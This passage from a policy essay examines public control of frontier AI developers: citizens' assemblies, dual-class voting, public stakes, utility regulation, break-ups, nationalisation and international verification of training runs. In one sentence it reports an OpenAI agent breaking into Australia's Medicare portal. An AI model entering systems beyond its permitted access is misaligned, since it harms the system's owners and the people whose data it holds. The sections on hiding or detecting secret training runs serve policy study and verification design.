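They place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise belongs there too, since its own staff decided what to adopt. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. A process can therefore have power without being very democratic, and it is also common for a democratic process to have little power.

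A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that making a process binding before it is good enough could lock in a bad decision, for instance if the members were unrepresentative or poorly informed. They think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision has large effects on outsiders who can't avoid them. By that standard, a developer's choice of safety limits would qualify more easily than a chatbot's tone, although companies have mostly asked the public about tone.

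The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how a citizens' assembly can end up with less power than it was promised. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met over seven weekends to work out how France could fairly cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They produced 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put into effect directly.

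Macron rejected three proposals, including a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where the train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Estimates of the share of proposals the government adopted depend on whether weakened proposals count. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, puts the share at more than 60%, but counts limited to proposals adopted in full are far lower.

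Macron's promise sounded like level 2 or 3, but it was not legally binding. A more reliable promise would set out in advance who may reject a proposal, on what grounds and by when. Parts of the convention's work still became law. Taiwan's assembly was also only advisory, but the legislature acted on the same subject within months. A sponsor's willingness to act can matter more than the formal level, though members cannot force a sponsor to act.

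### Four objections

Sponsors can avoid an unwelcome answer by choosing the question. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public how a chatbot should behave, but removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone couldn't make a model do that. This was reasonable for a training experiment, but it limited the public to discussing what the method could deliver. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls such exercises little more than "dressed up" market research because they never ask whether companies should build the technology at all. An assembly could have the right to change its question, and an independent group could choose the expert witnesses.

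Another objection is that lay people can't judge technical matters. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies shouldn't diagnose technical failures or run emergencies, which need speed, expertise and sometimes secret information, but that they are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, an assembly couldn't have worked out how the agent got in, but it could have judged whether the company was right to wait about four weeks before telling the agency that ran the portal.

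The same division would help with the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers could estimate both, and an assembly could advise Congress on how to weigh them. The assembly would have to recommend general rules, because a body that meets over several months can't review models that change every week.

Assembly members are also unelected, and voters can't remove them if they make a mistake. This is a strong reason not to let 150 people make national law alone. In Ireland, assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, but voters made the final decision in referendums. Members have one advantage over politicians because they don't have to raise campaign money or win re-election, though lobbyists could still try to influence the organisers or the choice of witnesses.

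The most serious objection to public deliberation on AI is that developers can ignore the result. A legislature could require them to publish a reply to each recommendation by a deadline, with reasons for any refusal. This would be a small burden and would leave the decision with the company. A binding vote on safety limits would require a statute or a change to the company's governing rules, such as adding the public board seats covered in the next section.

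*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of both developers and governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would be willing to slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. That trust would require evaluators who can check what each developer is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. Ordinary people with no stake in the race might be more credible witnesses than a company's paid evaluator. But the assembly would need money, access to the evaluators' findings and cooperation from Washington and Beijing, and whoever provided any of these could gain influence over it.

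## Changing who owns or directs AI companies

A citizens' assembly can only advise an AI company unless the people who control the company agree to be bound by its decisions. Some politicians want to change who controls these companies. Their proposals affect claims on profits, which entitle the holder to part of what the company pays out or sells for, and control rights, which are the legal power to appoint directors or decide what the company does. An ordinary share carries both, but a company's charter can separate them, as it does at most of the leading AI developers.

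### How a minority of shares can outvote the rest

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 14 that carry ten votes each, and the other 86 carry one vote each. The founders then have 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, but a claim on only 14% of the profits. In general, if a fraction s of the shares carry k votes each and the rest carry one, the holders of the special shares have ks/(ks + 1 − s) of the votes. If the special shares carry ten votes each, their holders have a majority when they own more than one eleventh of the company, about 9%.

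Suppose a law gives the public half of the equity by making the company issue 100 new shares to a public fund. The founders' claim on profits falls to 7%, but their share of the votes depends on what kind of shares the fund gets.

| New shares for the public | Public's claim on profits | Public's votes | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with no vote | 50% | 0% | 62% |
| 100 with one vote each | 50% | 31% | 43% |
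| 14 with ten votes each, 86 with one | 50% | 50% | 31% |

With one-vote shares, the founders could outvote the public with the support of fewer than a third of the other private shareholders. Even in the last row, the public could block a proposal but would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass one.

### Who appoints the directors now

The founders in this example are in much the same position as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. The table shows who has the final say at the five developers. The figures for Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are from 2025.

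| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints and removes all of them | The foundation, although its board largely overlaps with the company's |
| Anthropic | An independent trust chooses a majority; shareholders choose the rest, and the founders have 50.1% of their votes | The trust, by replacing directors |
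| Google | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | Only Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive |
| xAI | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk dominates | Only Musk, who is also chief executive |

OpenAI's foundation held about 26% of the company's shares when the current structure began in October 2025, but it controls the board through special rights. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined those rights before they allowed the restructuring. Under the conditions they obtained, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

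Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company and control a single special share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders.

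Another special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and they choose their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power exempts Anthropic from some stock-exchange rules, including one requiring an independent nominating committee. The company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

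OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This legally protects directors if they put safety before profit but doesn't force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

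Founder control protects founders from impatient investors, whether the founders are careful or careless. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

### Two tests of restraint from within

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. A non-profit board then had full control of OpenAI, and its investors had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost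 their seats.

A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The episode still shows that a board with every legal power can lose a dispute if the staff would rather work elsewhere. Directors appointed by the public would have the same problem.

Anthropic's safety framework, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker commitment, saying it might delay development if the risk was serious and it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk, with some outside review.

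The argument is reasonable, but it means the company would no longer promise to stop when stopping would hurt it most. The board must approve changes to the framework after consultation with the trust, and neither is publicly known to have objected. Mowshowitz likewise reads the October prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A different board might have kept the pledge, but it would have faced the same rivals.

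### A public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan for public ownership, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on 18 June 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would make each AI company pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give a public fund half of its equity. The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. If a company later issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number.

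The fund would receive half of every class of share, as in the last row of the voting table. This would stop founders from keeping control by giving the public inferior shares. But Anthropic has one share that carries 50.1% of the general votes and another that elects most of the board. The bill would apparently make it issue a second share of each kind. The public and the trust would then have equal power over most of the board, and it is unclear what would happen if they disagreed.

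Seven commissioners would vote the shares and place as many representatives on each board as the votes allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits on removal at other agencies, so a president might gain more direct control than the bill provides for.

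The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. These goals can conflict, and the list has no order of priority. For example, delaying a model might improve safety but threaten solvency.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% annually. That would take about $350 billion a year. The bill bars any distribution that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because the fund would own half the shares and private shareholders would receive the same amount for the other half. Companies spending heavily on computers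 are unlikely to be able to pay that much soon.

Existing owners would immediately hold a smaller share of their company. *An End to AI Competition?*, from American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, which halves each owner's portion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge this in court as unconstitutional. The companies could also lose foreign customers. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects people abroad to distrust an AI company partly owned by the US government, much as Americans distrust China's Huawei.

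Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to go further, arguing that the public needs some control over the companies as well as part ownership, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*. His campaign plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), supports the 50% stake and would also have the public elect or appoint "50%+1" of the directors at every frontier developer. The extra seat would prevent an evenly split board from deadlocking. The public or its officials, rather than shareholders, would then control the choice of chief executive and, through it, the pace of development.

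The plan cites Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor as a precedent, but the comparison is loose. Norway owns 67% of Equinor and influences the board through its shareholder votes, but by convention it keeps ministers and civil servants off the board. Nebraska is a closer model, since voters there elect the boards of large public electricity suppliers. On 3 December El-Sayed called for a pause in frontier research and a cabinet-level safety agency (Stanton, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout*). He has not yet taken office, and his plan is not a bill.

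President Trump has shown interest in much smaller, voluntary stakes. *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has suggested giving the government 5%, worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation at the time. A stake of that size would give the government some of the profit but no control over the company's decisions. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. Panellists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest he might also want government contracts or Trump's goodwill.

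A public stake answers the complaint that a few owners collect the profits while everyone bears the risk. If the stake carries enough votes, it also partly answers the objection that nobody consented to the companies' power. But it gives the government a reason to regulate weakly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which the government would want to see grow. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Senator Angus King asks whether officials would pass a rule that reduced the profits of a company the government partly owned.

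Good evidence supports this worry. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water suppliers under two American environmental laws. The publicly owned ones broke the laws significantly more often and were less likely to face penalties. Regulators may find it hard to fine another part of government, because the money comes from taxpayers and the offender has political allies. In the AI case, Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* reports that the US departments that bought into private companies in 2025 promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments.

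A smaller, non-voting stake would reduce the conflict, but also the public's influence. Sanders cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a model, and that fund owns at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled.

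A single public shareholder in every developer could in theory end the race between them by voting for all of them to slow down. But the Sanders bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors' behaviour, so voting for a pause at five companies at once might be illegal, even if the aim was safety. American Action Forum worries instead that representatives with identical goals would coordinate anyway and weaken competition for customers. Congress could resolve this by allowing joint votes on specified safety measures and forbidding them on prices or products.

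### Duties like those of a public utility

El-Sayed also wants to regulate AI companies like public utilities, according to *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (Roth, 2026). An American electricity company can have private owners, but a state commission sets its prices, makes it serve every customer on fair terms and must usually approve a new power plant. A similar commission for AI could decide what developers charge and whether they may build a large data centre or start a large training run. The owners would keep their shares, but commissioners would control some of their most important decisions. Governors usually appoint utility commissioners, though voters elect them in some states.

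Commissions often set prices so that

allowed revenue = operating costs + permitted return × capital invested.

If a developer has $5 billion of operating costs and $40 billion of computers, a 10% return on the computers allows it $9 billion of revenue, leaving aside wear and tear. If the commission then approves its purchase of another $10 billion of computers, its permitted profit rises by $1 billion. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this kind of rule can encourage a company to invest too much. In AI, it would reward a developer for acquiring more computing power, the opposite of what supporters of slower development want.

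The duty to serve everyone also fits AI badly, because a developer should be able to refuse a customer who wants help breaking into a hospital's network. The duty could protect a small business that depends on a model from a sudden price rise or from being cut off in favour of a competitor, but the law would need exceptions. Price regulation is designed mainly for monopolies, and frontier developers still compete. Licences for large training runs could provide most of the safety benefit without price controls.

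Commissions can be captured too. The Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to a man shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator, in return for his help in that role.

Utility regulation would mainly address objections about unfair prices and access. It would also partly address the objection about consent, because officials answerable to voters would make some of the big decisions. It would do less about secret uses of internal models unless the commission also had inspectors.

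### Separation and break-up

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wants lawmakers to consider breaking up the largest AI companies. She argues that conflicts of interest arise when one dominant company controls a critical technology, the inputs needed to make it and its distribution. Senator Josh Hawley told Chalfant that he would rather break up big technology companies than have the government own them.

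The Sanders bill would make companies separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days, so that the public's stake covered only the AI part. Afterwards, according to Leddy, the two parts couldn't own each other's shares, lend to each other or share directors. Google would have to spin off DeepMind, and SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rockets. Ninety days is very short compared with the two years the telephone company AT&T took to carry out its court-approved break-up in the 1980s.

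El-Sayed's plan would instead make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up their "controlling interests" in frontier developers. This would cover Google's and Meta's own laboratories but might not affect Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, which Mowshowitz explains carry no ordinary votes. Google and Amazon are more likely to influence Anthropic through its need for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A break-up that dealt only with shares would leave these contracts in place.

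Separating an AI laboratory from its parent company would also leave in place the companies that bring AI to customers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that people use AI through search engines, web browsers, app stores and voice assistants, so rules for a few frontier developers can't deal with everything that makes those developers powerful. A separated laboratory could still depend on its former parent for customers. A law could require cloud companies and app stores to treat all developers alike, but someone would have to enforce it.

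Separating a laboratory from its parent company moves decisions about it from the parent's managers to the new company's managers. The new shareholders might be no more careful than the old ones. Separation addresses the fear of concentrated power better than it addresses the other objections, because each company would control less and several independent groups with similar models could check one another.

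But a break-up could make it harder to slow AI development. If a voluntary pause required every developer to comply, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the pause would have a 59% chance of holding with five developers (0.9⁵) and a 35% chance with ten. These figures are invented, and real competitors influence one another, but more participants usually make an agreement harder to keep. A newly independent laboratory might also hurry to release products because it could no longer rely on its parent's profits, but it might have less money to train models. Separation alone could therefore speed up AI development or slow it down, whereas a binding limit on every developer would work regardless of how many there were.

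### Public laboratories and computing

Governments can also build models themselves or pay for computers that independent researchers can use. Public officials or scientists then decide what this publicly funded research covers, and taxpayers bear the cost, while private companies keep all the decisions they already make.

Public institutions can train large language models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with its weights and training details. It was well behind the best commercial models, and matching those would cost far more. In 2026 Britain set up a £500 million (about $675 million) fund for domestic AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fund has to support many companies, and it is less than a tenth of the $7.3 billion that the Journal reported Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

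A smaller budget could still buy expertise. Public scientists who had trained a model could better judge whether a developer's excuses for a failed safeguard were plausible. They could also study safety questions that companies have no commercial reason to investigate, and later work as inspectors. Their experience would partly answer the objection that outsiders know too little about private models, but they would still need legal access to see what a company was running.

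A public laboratory that tried to match the most capable models would add another competitor to the race. If it also published the weights of its best models, as Apertus's developers did, nobody could recall them. A government could avoid both problems by funding work on testing and safeguards instead of trying to build the most capable model.

### Nationalisation

If a government took over every frontier developer in the country, officials would decide which models to train, who could use them and when to stop. They could end the race between domestic developers without negotiating with each company's managers, and no private owner would profit from risks to the public.

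Taking over AI companies would be very expensive because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Buying these two companies at those prices would cost more than a third of a year's federal spending. A president would probably also need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman couldn't seize the steel mills on his own authority. Buying a company also doesn't guarantee that its researchers will stay, as OpenAI's employees showed in 2023.

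Supporters of a single AI project sometimes compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, but very few elected officials knew what it was doing. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Despite the secrecy, scientists inside the project passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Critics of public ownership can therefore accept much of the case against the companies and still prefer them to the state. Brown (2026), in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, calls even Sanders's 50% stake "frighteningly authoritarian". That is an exaggeration, because the bill requires the commission to publish its votes and leaves half of each company in private hands. It would be a fairer description of full nationalisation, which would increase the risk of a coup by putting the strongest AI systems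 under the same command as the army and police. Nationalisation also wouldn't bind foreign developers, so officials might continue the race against China with fewer people able to object.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a private company can restrain a government by refusing to help it. Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline to drop these restrictions, and Amodei refused.

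Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The government normally uses such laws against suppliers it considers a security risk. Anthropic sued, and two courts issued preliminary rulings. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures before her, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the sanction under the other law.

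By refusing, Anthropic avoided agreeing to uses it thought dangerous and brought a disagreement over surveillance and weapons into public view. But the department reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day the deadline passed. OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses, although it also accepted the department's standard of any lawful purpose. A company's refusal can keep a capability from a government only if no other supplier has a comparable model, which is less likely in a market with several suppliers.

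The threat of punishment may also deter other companies from resisting government pressure. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract, but a smaller developer that relied on government work might not survive a similar sanction. Anthropic's trust offered little protection because its powers over the board were designed to resist pressure from shareholders, not from a customer that could also use the law.

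Private refusal is therefore a weak check, but some forms of public control would remove it. If Anthropic had been regulated as a utility, a duty to serve could have made it accept the contract. If a public fund had held half the votes, its representatives might have pressed Amodei in a private board meeting to give way, and the public might never have heard about the dispute.

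## Inspections across borders

American officials can't inspect a Chinese AI laboratory, and a government that slows its own developers may fear that a rival's developers will overtake them. When an interviewer asked US vice president JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

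Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that governments may accept limits on AI only if they can check that others keep to them. They give the example of a badly secured AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one country secures its systems, terrorists can use another country's, and the careful country faces much the same danger with a weaker AI industry.

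Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every very large model for weapons-related abilities before releasing it widely. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, each would need to know four things about the other: whether it had trained and used its declared models as it claimed, whether those models passed the tests, whether its known data centres were also doing undeclared work, and whether it had large hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would evade whichever check was weakest, so careful testing of declared models would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden data centres.

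### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on a similar problem for decades. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses.

The process starts with a declaration. A country under full safeguards tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and gives it the design of the plants that handle it. For AI, the owners of large computing clusters would declare where the clusters are and what they are used for. Baker and colleagues would require this only for clusters as powerful as thousands of advanced chips, which leaves out small companies and home computers. Companies would also declare model weights, training data and code, through systems that let inspectors test these without seeing them.

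IAEA inspectors then check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

An AI inspector could count chips in the same way. But training doesn't use chips up, so the inspector would also have to check how they are used over time. A domestic count would also miss chips that companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. New American restrictions in November 2026 may reduce both.

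Between visits, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has opened a container or moved material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the entrances used to move chips in and out of a data centre, with cameras inside to detect anyone adding, removing or modifying chips. It rates entrance monitoring as feasible within two years and cites START, a 1991 US-Soviet arms treaty, as a precedent. Inspectors can use cameras to confirm that the chips are still there, but not to determine what they are computing.

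IAEA inspectors weigh items and take samples to check the records against the material itself. Inspectors of an AI data centre could choose some of its declared computations and have a trusted computer repeat them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). But a random sample of the records can't include work that nobody recorded.

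The hardest step is entering places that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme despite regular IAEA visits to its declared sites. Since 1997, countries have been able to sign an Additional Protocol that lets the IAEA visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. The AI equivalent would be a right to enter an undeclared building that used a suspicious amount of electricity. Inspectors could use satellite images and information from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to decide where to look.

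### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between nuclear material and model weights is that people can copy weights. Inspectors can check a plant's inventory for missing plutonium, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Whoever has the copy can skip the training run. Inspectors might be able to oversee the training of new models, but they could hardly keep an inventory of every copy of existing ones.

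Cankaya and colleagues also point out that computing has many more lawful uses than the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. In most countries, a stock of weapons-grade uranium would be suspicious in itself, but a building full of AI chips might be training a frontier model, running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing, which is often what the company most wants to keep secret. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, whereas a finished computation may leave no evidence except the operator's records.

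### What a large training run reveals

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a country tried to carry one out in secret. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

The run would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 or eight years on 1,000. Scaling down the figures for xAI's Colossus suggests that 100,000 chips would cost about $3.5 billion with their supporting hardware and use as much electricity as 125,000 households. Other governments could notice the chip purchases, the power supply and the heat, but they would have to be quick, because the run could be over within a month.

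Electricity use alone doesn't show what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations and other scientific work can look like AI training, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

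More efficient training methods would make a secret run harder to spot. If they halved the necessary computation every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation, in 36 days on 10,000 chips. A country could also divide the original run among ten sites with 10,000 chips each, so that every site used a tenth of the power. The chips would lose time waiting for data from the other sites, but even if this slowed them by a third, the run would take only about 43 days. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a given ability out of reach forever. Verification could give governments time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before they spread.

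Hiding a training run inside a declared data centre might be easier than building a secret one. A site with 1 million chips has 365 million chip-days a year. If inspectors could account for these only to within 5%, the missing 18 million would be enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large plutonium-processing plants. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

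### Tools for checking what chips are doing

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods of governing AI and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. The table covers some of these methods and several from other researchers.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Exists, but doesn't cover companies that run their own computers |
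| Monitored entrances and cameras | Whether anyone has added or removed chips | The equipment exists; no AI agreement uses it |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test, without seeing the model | Exists in commercial chips; probably hackable |
| Repeating samples of a computation | Whether a company did the work it recorded | Experimental |
| Lightweight proofs | Whether a particular model produced an answer | Experimental |
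| Network taps that fingerprint traffic | Whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Detailed design; not built |
| Secure operation counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | Idea; no working prototype |

With confidential computing, two parties put encrypted material into a chip that runs only the program they both approved and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

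Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. As data passes through, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick a hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to them. The company can watch the inspectors' line to confirm that it carries only hashes. Because the company could hide information in some parts of a message or in its timing, the device also rewrites those parts and changes the timing.

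A demonstration version of the device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device should make it very hard to send the weights of a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself. It also depends on guards to make sure there are no other cables, and it can't help find hidden data centres.

Other researchers are working on ways to check the computation itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer could repeat selected blocks of a cloud company's work to check that the company had trained or run a model correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses differences in models' internal activity to check which model produced an answer, which takes much less computation than proving every step. Security against an opponent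 who can forge that activity without restriction remains an open problem, and a treaty would have to assume such an opponent.

Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are designed for debugging, not for resisting tampering. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started in 2027, they might not be in wide use until between 2032 and 2035. Requiring secure counters would be practical because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but that may have changed by then.

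*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that no government is known to have adopted, would ban large-scale training. An international body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips could run existing models but not easily train new ones.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No international body has the power to inspect AI developers or data centres. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand access to a foreign company's model on the EU market, but it has no such power over a foreign government.

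In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

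Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so an American warning might depend on a company choosing to tell the government.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to share good practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

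Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but no written statement from their meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Data-centre inspections would help little, because some military AI needs few chips and inspectors couldn't see whether a person had approved a strike.

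As of early December, there seems to be no public account of a separate November session of the dialogue, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its developers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

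### Sovereignty, espionage and distrust

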